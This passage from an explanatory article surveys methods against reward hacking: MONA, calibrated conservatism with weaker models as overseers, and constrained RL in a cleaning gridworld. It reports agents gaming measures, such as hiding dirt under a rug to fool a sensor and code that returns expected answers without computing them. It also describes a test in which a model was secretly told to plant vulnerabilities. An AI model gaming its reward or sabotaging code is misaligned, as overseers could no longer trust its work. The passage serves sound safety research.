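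In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace the perfect approval of the grid experiment with a trained classifier. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, against 99.9 percent with perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, where the original experiment used about a million, and attributes the failures to too little training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn an exploit.

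MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that returns the expected answers without computing them. Half shutting a valve could be such an exploit if the hatch leaks within the same ten minutes. Even then, an experienced engineer who had never thought about the hatch would probably disapprove of filling a tank fast with the vent half shut, because of the pressure.

### Adjusting caution to observed harm

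*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* sets the weight of an impact penalty while the agent works. At each decision the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) − λ Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|,

where *U* is its own score, *a*₀ is a safe fallback action and each *q*ᵢ is the opinion of one overseer. This is the attainable utility penalty with any kind of score in place of the auxiliary goals, so an overseer can be a smaller language model or a simple rule. After each decision, the weight changes by

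λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the operator will accept and η is the step size. Harm makes the agent more cautious and a clean result makes it slightly less so.

If λ starts at 0, and a weight of Λ is enough to make the agent always choose the fallback, then the average harm over the first *n* decisions is at most

α + (Λ/η + 1)/*n*.

With Λ = 2 and η = 0.1, the second term is 21/*n*. It adds 21 percentage points to the target after 100 decisions and 0.2 after 10,000. The bound holds even if someone picks the situations to make the agent fail.

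The researchers tested this on 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time they secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. The fallback was the least thorough solution, which never contained a planted vulnerability.

| Setting | Chosen solutions with a vulnerability | Tasks solved |
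|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5 percent | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20 percent | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker models kept the stronger one close to each target, but at the 5 percent target the stronger model solved only half as many tasks as it did without restraint. Performance suffered less in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where a target of 15 percent cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of points.

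The guarantee assumes that the fallback does no harm, that the overseers always score other actions at least slightly differently from it, and that the operator observes the harm. In the programming test, the researchers knew after each task whether the chosen solution contained a vulnerability, because they had ordered the vulnerabilities. If the tank's operator used the vent reading as ℓ, every day of leaking through the hatch would count as harmless and make the program less cautious. The guarantee also applies to a long-run average, and the paper says it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

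### When the exploits are known

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid could either vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin or hide it under a rug. A sensor counted the squares that didn't look dirty. When trained on the sensor alone, the robot scored 23 but delivered no dirt to the bin.

The remedy charged the robot for each piece of dirt that it covered, and for any piece that it still held at the end. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view has been covered, carried off and kept, or delivered, so over an episode

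rise in sensor score = pieces delivered + cost.

A hard cap on the cost would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given rise in the score, but the experiment used an ordinary penalty without a cap. The retrained robot again scored 23, used no rugs and delivered two of the four pieces. According to the paper, it also ended the episode holding a third piece, which is the second exploit on the list, though it may just have run out of time.

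The robot needed help to get even that far, because when it explores at random it finds the rug much sooner than the bin. Half of each training batch therefore came from recorded demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's performance fell back towards its old level. The experiment also used only one layout.

The equation is exact because the designer had listed everything that can happen to a piece of dirt. The equivalent for the tank would be a list of every exit, which the operator did not have. *Correlated Proxies* objects more generally that constraints only shift the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

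### What restraint costs

The main objection to all these methods is that they make systems worse at their work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even where the measure works well, and are probably not worth the lost performance. It is more favourable to short-sighted training with approval, the company's own method, and notes that most of the alternatives are untested in leading AI systems.

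The experiments partly support this view. Quantilizers barely improved on imitation, and early stopping gave up as much as 44 percent of the reward. MONA can also limit performance. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it would probably never have found the 37th move with which the program AlphaGo surprised the best human Go players, because no overseer would have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first.

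But part of the apparent loss isn't real. In the programming experiment, MONA did worse on the measured reward but better on the true one, and in all five tests of χ² the unrestrained policy did worst. The fair comparison is with the best that a system could do without gaming its reward. By that comparison, the loss is hard to predict, as the gap between the diabetes and pandemic simulations shows. The loss also matters less for a narrow system whose failure would be dangerous. A terminal can more easily accept lower throughput to keep vapour out of the yard than an AI company can accept a model that plans worse than its competitors'.

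The methods also differ in what a designer has to know before using them.

| Method | What the designer must already know | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A base policy that rarely does harm, and how rarely | Harm up to 1/*q* times the base policy's true rate |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | A tolerable reference policy, and how well the measure tracks the truth under it | A weight too low to prevent reward hacking |
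| Early stopping | The largest possible angle between measure and purpose | Possibly no protection at all |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | Approval for harmful steps that look useful |
| Calibrated conservatism | A harmless fallback, and the harm after each decision | Less caution while unseen harm continues |
| Cost for known exploits | The exploits | The system uses another one |

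Only the last method requires the designer to know the exploit. Early stopping and calibrated conservatism don't, but at the tank they fail for much the same reason, because both need an estimate or observation of the harm, which the vent sensor misses. Quantilizers, reference policies and approval rely on what experienced people do or would accept. The hatch seal had hardly leaked before the program took over, so staying close to the crew's habits would have protected the yard even though nobody on the crew could have explained why.
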